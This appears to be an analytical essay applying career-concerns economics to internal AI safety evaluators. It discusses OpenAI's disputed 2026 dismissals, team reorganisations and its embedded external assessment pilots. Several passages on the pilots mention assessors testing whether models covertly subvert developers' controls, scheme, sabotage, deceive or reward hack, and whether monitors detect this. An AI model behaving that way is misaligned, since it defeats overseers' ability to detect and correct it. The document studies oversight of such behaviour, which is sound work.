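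According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The letter said that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI rejected this account. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information-handling rules, and it did not link the dismissals to METR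 or to the Hugging Face incident. It did not publish the details of the violations. It also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, some of which reportedly used disappearing messages. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages fit both accounts, since people use them to hide leaks or just to keep conversations private.

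If the researchers are right, their case is a real example of Bar-Isaac and Deb's problem, because the contacts that gave them standing with outside safety groups made them lose it at OpenAI. If OpenAI is right, they lost their jobs over how they handled information, and an evaluator who follows the rules can find any number of problems without risking her job. Neither side says OpenAI dismissed anyone for testing a model too carefully.

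Other evaluators have to decide how to behave without knowing who is right. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Suppose losing her job would cost an evaluator $500,000. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the researchers' account is correct, and that if it is, working closely with outsiders raises her risk of dismissal by one percentage point. The expected cost is $2,500. In the earlier example, the harm to her reputation from skipping the transcripts was worth about $510. If careful work required her to consult outsiders, a small fear of dismissal could therefore outweigh the ordinary rewards of a good reputation. Nobody has published evidence of whether OpenAI's evaluators became more cautious.

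The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer would help show whether the three cases were part of a pattern. Their letter shows that the public can be a real audience for safety staff, though it came only after the three had lost their jobs.

### The Preparedness team

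A company reorganisation can also change who judges an evaluator. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

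The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. It told The Next Web that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk, so the dispute is largely about whether a Preparedness team still existed.

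The Next Web presents arguments for both readings. A single team can be held to account for its judgment about a dangerous model, whereas the new arrangement puts the people making that judgment inside the teams that ship the product. But a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work beside the engineers can raise problems early. OpenAI also slowed a model's release in August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so the company could still act on a warning.

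Career-concerns theory doesn't clearly settle the question either. In the team formula, splitting ten evaluators who share one record into two groups of five would raise each member's effort from 0.08 to 0.15. But if the new groups also included the people who build the models, the evaluators' own contribution would again become harder to see. A research manager who needs to launch a model may also reward different qualities than a head of safety would.

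Frequent changes of leadership probably weaken the incentive. Scandinaro ran Preparedness for only about five months before he moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. An evaluator who has spent a year earning her manager's good opinion loses some of the benefit if he leaves. If there were a 40% chance of this before her next promotion, and his successor knew nothing about her, her effort in the basic example would fall from 0.45 to 0.27. Written reviews and colleagues' recommendations would preserve part of her reputation, so the actual drop should be smaller.

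### Evaluators who care about safety anyway

Many evaluators would test carefully without any of these incentives. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how technology companies have hired idealistic people to build safeguards into their products. In the sign example, the care level of 1 that an evaluator chooses for her own reasons can represent this motive. A stake of 1 in a record that rewards care raises her care level to 1.45, so in that example reputation simply adds to her sense of mission. Two well-known economics papers explain why reputation might not simply add to it.

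In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied workers who value their employer's mission. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the employer and M to the worker, her effort e is the chance of success, and that effort costs her e²/2. With a bonus of b for success, she chooses e = b + M. As long as the job is attractive enough for her to take, the employer's best choice of bonus is (1 − M)/2. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.5 and makes an effort of 0.5. One with an M of 0.4 gets a bonus of only 0.3 but makes an effort of 0.7.

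The employer offers the second worker less because she will work hard anyway, not because mission and rewards conflict in her mind. A developer might likewise do little to reward careful evaluators if it knew they were devoted to safety. This works well until they stop believing in the company. If the second worker's M fell to zero and her bonus stayed at 0.3, her effort would fall to 0.3, below that of the worker who never cared. A reorganisation or a controversial dismissal could have this effect on an evaluator even if it left her pay and prospects unchanged.

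Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, consider people who want to do good, earn money and have others think well of their motives. Rewards can backfire because they make the motive for a good deed less clear. Suppose half of a group of evaluators care about safety for its own sake and half care only about money. At first only the sincere ones stay overnight to read transcripts, so colleagues know that anyone who stays is sincere. The company then offers $150 for staying, and half of the others join in. Colleagues now think someone who stays has a two-thirds chance of being sincere. If a reputation for certain sincerity is worth $600 and a two-thirds chance is worth $400, a sincere evaluator who stays now gets $550, including the bonus, instead of $600. Some of the sincere evaluators may go home, although more of the others stay.

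A reputation for ability is less vulnerable to this problem, since a skilled evaluator who works for her career is still skilled. A rival developer that wants good biology tests may not care why she writes them. But managers and outside researchers also have to trust her to report bad news, and they may have doubts about someone who visibly gains from attention. The defenders of shares have their best point here, because a warning that costs her money is hard to attribute to greed.

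None of these audiences can reward a check that leaves no trace. If nobody will know whether an evaluator read the last 300 transcripts, neither her career nor her image gives her a reason to read them. Her only remaining motive is her own concern about what the model might do. A developer that relied on reputation and let that concern fade could get evaluations that look better while losing the checks that nobody sees.

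## Careful testing and honest reporting

Suppose the evaluator does read the last 300 transcripts. In three of them, the model seems to help a user rescue a failed experiment, although it scored low on that test. She thinks there is an even chance that the model has a dangerous ability the test missed. The release will probably go ahead as planned unless she raises an alarm, in which case it will be delayed while her colleagues investigate.

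Holmström's effort result concerns only whether the evaluator reads the transcripts. Reporting what she finds is a separate decision, and concern for her reputation can make her more careful but less willing to report problems. In the example of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, a higher reputational stake might lead her to find 18 of the dangerous ones instead of 12. But it might also make her more afraid of being wrong, so that she reports half of what she finds instead of nine-tenths. Her managers would then hear about 9 dangerous models instead of about 11.

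### An alarm as a risky project

The second half of Holmström's paper is about which risks managers take. A manager knows what investments are open to his firm, but his superiors don't. He can propose one or claim he found nothing worth proposing. If he proposes one, people will judge his talent by how it turns out.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a manager is able, and that a project would succeed 80% of the time under an able manager and 40% of the time under a less able one. Success would raise the estimate that he is able to 67%, and failure would lower it to 25%. The project has a 60% chance of success overall, so the estimate will on average stay at 50%. A manager who doesn't mind risk will therefore propose whatever suits the firm. One who dislikes risk would rather not invest at all, because he would be risking his career for no average gain. If he has to invest, he prefers a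 project whose failure he can blame on something else.

Raising an alarm is a similar gamble for an evaluator. Her colleagues will investigate, and what they find will change their opinion of her judgment. If she dislikes risk, she may say nothing, or she may write that the results deserve further study, which nobody can later prove wrong.

### Why nobody speaks up in the lemons example

In Holmström's next example, the manager can no longer prove to his superiors what the project's chances were, and the problem becomes severe even if he doesn't mind risk.

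In an evaluator's version of the example, only she can see her evidence, whose strength s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she is able, her alarm will prove right with probability s. If she isn't, it will prove right half the time, whatever s is. She doesn't know whether she is able, and the audience thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she is. Her employer wants her to raise the alarm whenever s is above one half, and the audience expects her to do so.

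If she raises an alarm and it proves right, the audience's estimate of her ability rises to 0.60. If it proves false, the estimate falls to 0.33. When s is one half, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average is 0.47. Keeping quiet is safer for her reputation, because the estimate then stays at 0.50. Able and less able evaluators are equally likely to have weak evidence, so the audience learns nothing about her ability from her silence.

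She loses on average because the audience can't see how strong her evidence was. It judges her by the average s of everyone who raises an alarm, which is 0.75. Only evaluators with stronger evidence than that can expect to gain, so the others stop raising alarms. Once the audience realises this, it expects an average s of 0.875 from those who still do, and everyone below that level stops too. The cutoff moves halfway to 1 each time, until nobody raises an alarm. Holmström compared this to George Akerlof's "lemons" model of the used-car market. That market also collapses because buyers can't judge quality, although the sellers of the best cars leave first.

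Most evaluators also care whether the AI model is dangerous. Suppose that, at even odds, speaking up is worth 0.05 to an evaluator for its own sake. With a reputational stake of 1, she expects to lose 0.033 by raising the alarm, so she raises it. With a stake of 2, she expects to lose 0.067 and keeps quiet, even though the same doubling of the stake doubled her effort in the basic two-year model.

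Careful work can also make it safer for an evaluator to raise an alarm. If colleagues could see that her evidence gave even odds of a real problem, they would not think less of her when the alarm proved false. Spending an extra day reproducing the model's behaviour may turn a private suspicion into evidence they can check. The lemons problem should therefore be worst for vague suspicions and for evaluators who have no time to document them.

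### When a later failure exposes her silence

Nobody learns how a project would have turned out if the manager never proposed it. An evaluator has less protection, because a danger she kept quiet about may cause a failure after release. We can add this to the lemons example by giving each real danger that she doesn't report some chance of coming to light. The audience still expects her to speak up whenever s is above one half. For an evaluator with even odds, the averages are:

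| Chance that an unreported danger comes to light | Estimate of her ability if she keeps quiet | Estimate if she raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 10% | 0.498 | 0.467 |
| 50% | 0.487 | 0.467 |
| 100% | 0.467 | 0.467 |

Silence loses its advantage only if every unreported danger comes to light. With a 10% chance of exposure, a missed danger would have to carry an extra penalty of 0.62 to make silence as risky as speaking, which is more than her whole reputation of 0.50. A public scandal might be that damaging. But a false alarm is one person's mistake, while several teams usually share the blame for a missed danger, as they did after the Hugging Face incident. If a log showed that she had opened the three transcripts, her silence would be harder to excuse, but if she knew about the log, she might not open them.

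People who lose from a false alarm have a reason to publicise the evaluator's mistake. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models regulators who set prices for an electricity company. The company complains if a regulator is wrongly tough but stays silent if she is wrongly generous, so outsiders hear about only one kind of mistake. Able regulators still try to make the right decision, but less able ones sometimes make generous decisions to avoid complaints that would damage their reputations. Similarly, a product team inside an AI developer will remember a false alarm that delayed its launch, but it has no reason to complain when an evaluator wrongly clears a model.

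Leaver tested the idea on state utility regulators in the US, expecting that longer terms would make them worry less about their reputations. Regulators with longer terms opened more price reviews when companies' costs were falling, which is when a review is most likely to help customers. Each extra year in the term was associated with household electricity bills about $20 a year lower. The data contradicted the rival theory that companies find it easier to corrupt regulators who stay longer. This evidence is indirect, because the length of a term may affect a regulator in other ways, but it suggests that secure jobs could make evaluators more willing to raise alarms.

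### Agreeing with the boss

An evaluator who speaks up may still slant her report towards her manager's opinion, and *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows why. A manager who wants her to work hard has to judge her report, but if he will never learn the truth, he can only compare it with his own rough estimate. She then has a reason to find out what he thinks.

Suppose an evaluator's tests put a model's danger at 8 out of 10, and she hears that her manager thinks it is about 4. If the tests and what she heard are equally good guides to his opinion, she is most likely to please him by reporting 6. If he mistook her report for independent evidence and averaged it with his own estimate of 4, he would arrive at 5. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay altogether, because it encourages effort but makes reports less honest.

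Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in this position should hide his opinion until the report is in, but bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their views clear. It suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with him. A research manager who has promised executives a launch date may face the same pressure. Even if he keeps his views on the model to himself, the date strongly hints at what he hopes to hear.

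### Following the herd

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) found that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know to protect their reputations. Suppose two evaluators test the same model in turn. Each has a 50% chance of being able. An able evaluator gets the right answer 90% of the time and a less able one 50% of the time, so each is right 70% of the time on average. Before any testing, there is a 60% chance that the model is safe.

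The first evaluator reports that the model is safe, but the second evaluator's test indicates danger. The two results cancel out, leaving a 60% chance that the model is safe. If the audience takes the second evaluator's report at face value and later learns the truth, it will put the chance that she is able at 64% if she was right and 17% if she was wrong. She can expect that estimate to average 36% if she reports danger and 45% if she reports safety, so she reports safety. An audience that understands this learns nothing from her report, so two reports of safety are no stronger evidence than one.

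Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to make similar mistakes, so that a disagreement would suggest that someone was incompetent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that Scharfstein and Stein's simple model needs this assumption only in a special case, which in the example above would be an AI model that was exactly as likely to be safe as dangerous. Herding can therefore arise more easily than Scharfstein and Stein believed. Even so, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* finds that people herd more when their information is highly correlated, as it would be for evaluators who use the same harness and grader, and less when they already have a high reputation. A developer could reduce herding by having evaluators submit their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

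### True reports that look biased

An evaluator may also worry that her report will make her look biased. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants but might be mistaken for someone with an agenda. Suppose 20% of evaluators are so worried about AI that they always report danger. The other 80% honestly report their test results, which are right 90% of the time, and half of all models are dangerous. Reporting no danger would prove an evaluator unbiased, since biased evaluators always report danger. If she reports danger, the chance that she is unbiased falls from 80% to 78% if she is right and to 29% if she is wrong.

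Morris shows that if advisers care enough about looking unbiased, their advice conveys no information. This can happen even when an adviser protects her reputation only so that people will listen to her next warning, so an evaluator devoted to safety could be more prone to it than a cynical one. In this model, concern for reputation also has the benefit of leading biased advisers to tone down their advice.

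An evaluator with hard evidence of danger may still hide it to protect her reputation. Orzach's (2025) *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* models an adviser who can hide a fact but can't invent one. Suppose 80% of evaluators are neutral and the rest are worried about AI. The worried ones search harder and find proof of danger 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the neutral ones. If everyone reported what they found, observers who saw an evaluator's proof would lower their estimate of the chance that she was neutral from 80% to 67%. Her thoroughness would make her look like an alarmist, and if she cared enough about this, she would hide the proof.

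Orzach finds that advisers who care strongly about their reputations will disclose everything if they can commit to doing so before they see the results, because refusing to commit would look like bias. A developer could have evaluators register their tests in advance and promise to report every outcome. Someone would have to enforce the promise, and it would be hard to word it so that it covered an unexpected finding in three transcripts.

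### Paying for false alarms

Holmström suggested that a stock option might make managers bolder, since it gains value from success but protects them from losses. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) recommends paying advisers when their recommendations fail. In its model, an adviser privately knows how confident she is in a project. Her employer sees the outcomes of the projects she recommends, but not of those she never mentions. She therefore keeps some good projects to herself, even though she wants what her employer wants.

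In the lemons example, an evaluator at even odds needs an extra 0.033 on average to speak up, which she could get from a payment worth 0.067 after each false alarm. That payment is about $13,300 if a reputation for ability is worth $200,000, as in the earlier example. A bonus of $13,300 for each correct alarm would persuade her equally well. But if evaluators speak up whenever s is above one half, 62.5% of their alarms are correct, so the bonus would cost an average of about $8,300 per alarm, compared with $5,000 for the false-alarm payment. Most of the bonus would go to evaluators whose evidence was strong enough for them to speak up anyway. In the paper's numerical example, paying for failure is 39% cheaper.

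The reward need not be cash. Lukyanov and colleagues mention guaranteed employment, or an appraisal based on whether the decision was reasonable when the adviser made it. They recommend that an employer who can offer only limited protection after failures use all of it before adding bonuses for success.

Their model leaves out hidden effort, which matters a great deal for evaluators. Without any payment, an evaluator whose alarm proves right ends up 0.27 better off than one whose alarm proves false, which gives her a reason to check her evidence first. Paying for false alarms shrinks this difference to 0.20, while a bonus for correct ones widens it to 0.33. Paying for false alarms, the cheaper remedy, therefore encourages honesty but makes evaluators somewhat less careful. A developer could limit this effect by paying only evaluators who had documented their checks before raising the alarm.

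The payment in the lemons example also works only if the audience keeps expecting alarms at even odds. If the audience came to expect them only at s above 0.6, the same payment would fall slightly short. Lukyanov and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the adviser a large enough stake of her own in the project's success. An evaluator's concern about what the model might do could serve the same purpose.

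Even with the ideal payment, an employer would choose to leave some of the adviser's caution in place. The last project she holds back is barely worth having, so encouraging her to mention it costs more than it brings in. A developer that ignored harm to outsiders would also undervalue alarms, so it would tolerate more silence than the public would want.

Confidential review also protects the evaluator. If a colleague checks her alarm privately and dismisses it, nobody else needs to know that she was wrong. Lukyanov and colleagues find that such a review makes an adviser bolder at less cost than one whose rejections are public. But in their model, the reviewer never rejects a good project. A reviewer who wanted a launch to go ahead could dismiss a valid alarm, and the secrecy would protect him too.

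### Rewards for dramatic findings

Some evaluators have the opposite temptation. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an undated post that uses OpenAI's o1 model as an example, Leicht argues that journalists and social media reward organisations that find frightening abilities in new models. Alarming behaviour makes nearly as good a headline if it occurs in 1% of trials as in 50%. Developers may benefit too, because a dangerous skill at hacking shows that a model is powerful. Leicht thinks this draws evaluators towards testing what a model can do rather than what it is likely to do, which is harder to turn into a story.

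Leicht was writing about evaluation organisations, but an internal evaluator who hopes to build a reputation outside her company could have the same incentive. In the lemons example, attention worth 0.033 for each alarm, right or wrong, would exactly cancel her caution. Attention worth 0.10 would make her raise an alarm however weak her evidence was. Every other evaluator would do the same, so the audience would learn nothing from an alarm.

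Ambition can also make people contradict one another. Levy, in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers who care about their careers may disagree with others' recommendations too often. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, find that if being the only clever expert is valuable enough, the second expert will contradict the first. An evaluator who wants to be known for spotting what everyone else missed has a similar incentive. Lukyanov and colleagues warn that advisers who already know how able they are may take too many risks instead of too few.

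Leicht also worries that evaluators will lose credibility if they keep publishing alarming results and developers release the models anyway. He wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from blocking a release to allowing it without limits. This would discourage needlessly dramatic reports, because others could check whether the recommendation was sensible. But it would also make each alarm a riskier project in Holmström's sense, so an already nervous evaluator might say less. Leicht's complaint that alarming results have no consequences is weaker now than when he made it, because OpenAI slowed a release in August 2026 over a model's hacking abilities.

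### Which distortion should dominate

Nobody appears to have measured how often internal safety evaluators hide or exaggerate what they find, so the following predictions come from the models.

In the last days before a launch, the strongest pressures on an evaluator are likely to be to stay silent and to agree with her boss. Her evidence is often incomplete, her managers have made clear what they hope she will find, and a false alarm does immediate harm that everyone can trace to her. Less able evaluators are likely to be the most lenient, if they know their own limits. Herding is likely to matter more when several teams sign off in turn using the same tools, especially if the first to report is a senior person whom nobody wants to contradict.

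How the fear of looking biased affects an evaluator's reports depends on which bias her audience suspects. Executives may suspect an evaluator with friends in outside safety groups of alarmism, and the dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the real reason for them, could make such evaluators more cautious about raising concerns. Outside researchers are more likely to suspect her of loyalty to her employer. A clean result looks biased to them, so she might overstate a minor problem to prove her independence.

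Exaggeration should be most common once the release decision is settled and the findings go into papers, talks and system cards. By then, a dramatic result no longer delays the launch, and it may attract offers from other employers. Exaggerating should appeal most to little-known evaluators who think they are better than their reputations. The same person could therefore understate a danger in the release meeting and exaggerate it at a conference six months later. Outsiders who judge evaluators only by what they publish might worry about alarmism when the more serious problem was what those evaluators left unsaid before the release.

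## When outsiders check published evaluation results

If readers see only a system card, an evaluator gets no credit for reading the last 300 transcripts. An outsider who examined the work behind the card might notice whether the evaluator had read them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside groups examine some of this work from inside their offices. Career-concerns theory gives reasons why this could make their evaluators either more or less careful.

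### A second reading of the same work

Suppose the audience relies on one expert's reading of an evaluator's work, and the reading has a noise variance of 4. With R at 1, δ at 0.9 and the variance of ability at 1, her effort is 0.18. Then a second expert reads the same work and makes his own, independent mistakes. The average of the two readings has a noise variance of only 2. The audience now attributes a third of any surprise to her ability instead of a fifth, and her effort becomes:

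0.9 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.30

Four readings would raise it to 0.45. Dewatripont and colleagues note that their analysis also covers a jury of any size. The jurors' mistakes can follow any distribution, as long as ability is normally distributed and the mistakes are independent of it.

A second reading has more effect on an evaluator with more at stake. When R is 2, it raises her effort from 0.36 to 0.60. Higher stakes also make a second reading more harmful if care counts against her. In the sign example, an evaluator whose audience judged her by punctuality would cut her care from 0.82 to 0.70 if a second observer tracked her deadlines.

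The two readings are unlikely to be fully independent. Some of the noise comes from the work itself, such as a computing fault that spoiled part of a test, and it affects both readings. Experts who trained together or use the same tools may also make the same mistakes. If the noise in the two readings has a correlation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the variance only from 4 to 3, and her effort rises only to 0.23.

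### Testing the model again

Outsiders can also test the model themselves, which helps the audience distinguish a weak evaluation from an unusually difficult model. Dewatripont and colleagues give a similar example, which they call "increased precision". The audience sees a worker's result and an extra figure, z, which tends to be high when she was lucky. For any given result, a high z suggests that she owed much of it to luck, and extra effort makes a high z less likely because she needed less luck to reach that result. Under their general rule, publishing z therefore strengthens her incentive.

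Suppose that 3 of the 4 units of noise variance come from differences in how hard models are to evaluate. If an outsider's retest measured that difficulty exactly, the noise variance would fall to 1, and the evaluator's effort would rise from 0.18 to 0.45. A retest that removed only half of the variance from difficulty would raise effort to 0.26.

An outsider's retest can also contradict the internal evaluator. In the earlier example of 100 models, the thorough evaluator cleared 2 dangerous ones and the careless one cleared 14. If an outsider catches 60% of the dangers each missed, he will contradict the thorough evaluator about once and the careless one about eight times. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that an evaluator was thorough would lower it to about 13% after one such contradiction, or to 49% if the retest did not contradict her clean verdict. Retests therefore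 affect her reputation much as failures after release do, but they can reveal a mistake before the model hurts anyone.

### When a check makes evaluators less careful

An evaluator may relax if she expects somebody else to catch her mistakes. Suppose she values catching a danger, for its own sake, at 0.6, and testing well enough to catch it with probability q takes effort equal to q²/2 in the same units. Working alone, she chooses a q of 60%. If an outsider has an independent 50% chance of catching the same danger, her work makes a difference only when he would have missed it, so she cuts q to 30%. Together they catch 65% of dangers, instead of the 80% they would have caught if she had kept q at 60%. If the outsider has the same preferences and relies on her in turn, each settles on 37.5%, and together they catch 61%, hardly more than the 60% she caught alone.

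Her reputation can prevent this. If she also loses 0.6 whenever the outsider finds a danger she missed, she goes back to 60%. But she takes this loss only if somebody whose opinion matters to her learns that the test was hers.

She may also concentrate on the work she expects the outsider to check. In the earlier example of visible and unseen tasks, suppose her visible record has a noise variance of 4 and the outsider checks only the visible tasks. At a stake of 1, his check raises the value of her evaluation from 1.09 to 1.12. At a stake of 3, it lowers the value from 1.10 to 0.88, because she neglects the unseen tasks to improve the ones he will check. It would be harder for her to prepare for an outsider who picked transcripts at random.

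Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between observing what an expert does and observing the results. An expert who cares about her reputation, and whose actions are visible, may ignore what she privately knows and do what people expect an able expert to do. Her decisions then get worse, and her employer learns less about her ability.

For example, suppose the standard tests are best for 60% of models and an unusual test is best for the other 40%. The evaluator has a hunch about which kind of model she has. An able evaluator's hunch is right 90% of the time and a less able one's 60%. She is equally likely to be either, and she doesn't know which she is. If everyone followed their hunches, able evaluators would run the standard tests 58% of the time and less able ones 52%. An observer who saw only her choice would then put the chance that she was able at 53%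 if she ran the standard tests and 47% if she ran the unusual one. To appear able, she would therefore run the standard tests even when she suspected the unusual one was better, although she would be right about that two times in three.

If the observer saw only whether she had chosen correctly, his estimate would be 60% when she was right and 20% when she was wrong. If her hunch favoured the unusual test, she could expect his estimate to average 47% if she followed the hunch and 33% if she ignored it, so she would follow it.

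An outsider who sits in the evaluator's office mostly sees what she does, and it may be months before anyone knows whether she missed something. He can get some early evidence of this by retesting the model himself. Prat also found that information about actions and outcomes can be complements, so an outsider may learn more from watching her methods if he can see how her tests turned out.

### How close the outsider gets

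The easiest check is to read what the developer has published. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores what OpenAI disclosed about its o3 and o4-mini models. It gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired its training data. The system card said only that the data included public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Such a review shows what a system card leaves out, but not whether anyone checked the grader behind a published score.

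Outsiders who retest a model depend less on the developer's account. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent models and its own earlier versions. But such tests have mostly taken place shortly before release. Apollo Research, which argues for embedded evaluators, says some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model.

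An outsider can also review the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To find out how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it, OpenAI's staff retrained it themselves. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed its retraining process as a result, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Of the checks so far, this comes closest to having a second person review an evaluator's work.

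Embedded evaluators can combine all of these methods and follow up what they find, if the developer lets them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

### OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The assessors have different jobs:

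| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its training and tests, monitoring records |
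| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

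Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, quotes more of the terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and has preliminarily agreed to also assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

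These terms give outsiders more freedom than the sample contracts OpenAI published in November 2025. Those contracts required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, though some declined. It said payment never depended on the results.

### Transluce and the evaluators' own work

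Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will do the outside review most relevant to internal safety evaluators. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff will work at OpenAI and review tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They will also be able to read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and run some of their own tests.

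Outside assessors will also see OpenAI's safety cases. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses this term for a structured argument that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. In September, OpenAI made assessing these arguments its first priority for outside assessors, including whether its teams had followed the conditions in them.

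Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace, and must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce also controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it may not publish any results about internal-only models. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

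The pilot comes too late to affect how carefully anyone did the tests it reviews. It may affect later tests, because Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI's evaluators now have reason to expect that outsiders may read their transcripts.

Suppose an evaluator who leaves the 300 transcripts unread has a 10% chance of missing a broken grader. If outside reviewers examine one evaluation in four and find half of the broken graders in those they examine, her chance of exposure is 1.25%. If exposure lowered the perceived chance that she was able from 50% to 25%, it would cost her $50,000 at the earlier valuation, so skipping the transcripts would cost her $625 on average. This is slightly more than the $510 she stood to lose through a failure after release, and she would probably lose it sooner.

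The publication rules determine who would think less of an evaluator for a faulty test. If the report described the fault without naming her, outsiders couldn't hold it against her, but her managers could easily find out who had run the test. The public also can't judge the tests of any powerful model that OpenAI has not released, because the rules ban publishing results about internal-only models. According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix what assessors find before publication. This is sensible if a fault is dangerous, but it may also make a careless test look better by the time outsiders hear of it. The pilot seems more likely to raise an evaluator's stake in her managers' opinion than in anyone else's.

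The review could also encourage conformity. Because Transluce will examine how OpenAI's evaluators designed their tests, the evaluators may prefer familiar tests that are easy to defend. Transluce can partly avoid this by comparing OpenAI's results with those of its own tests on the models it can use.

### What Altman and Amodei promised

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

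NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety staff OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

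OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to talk to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging its safety claims.

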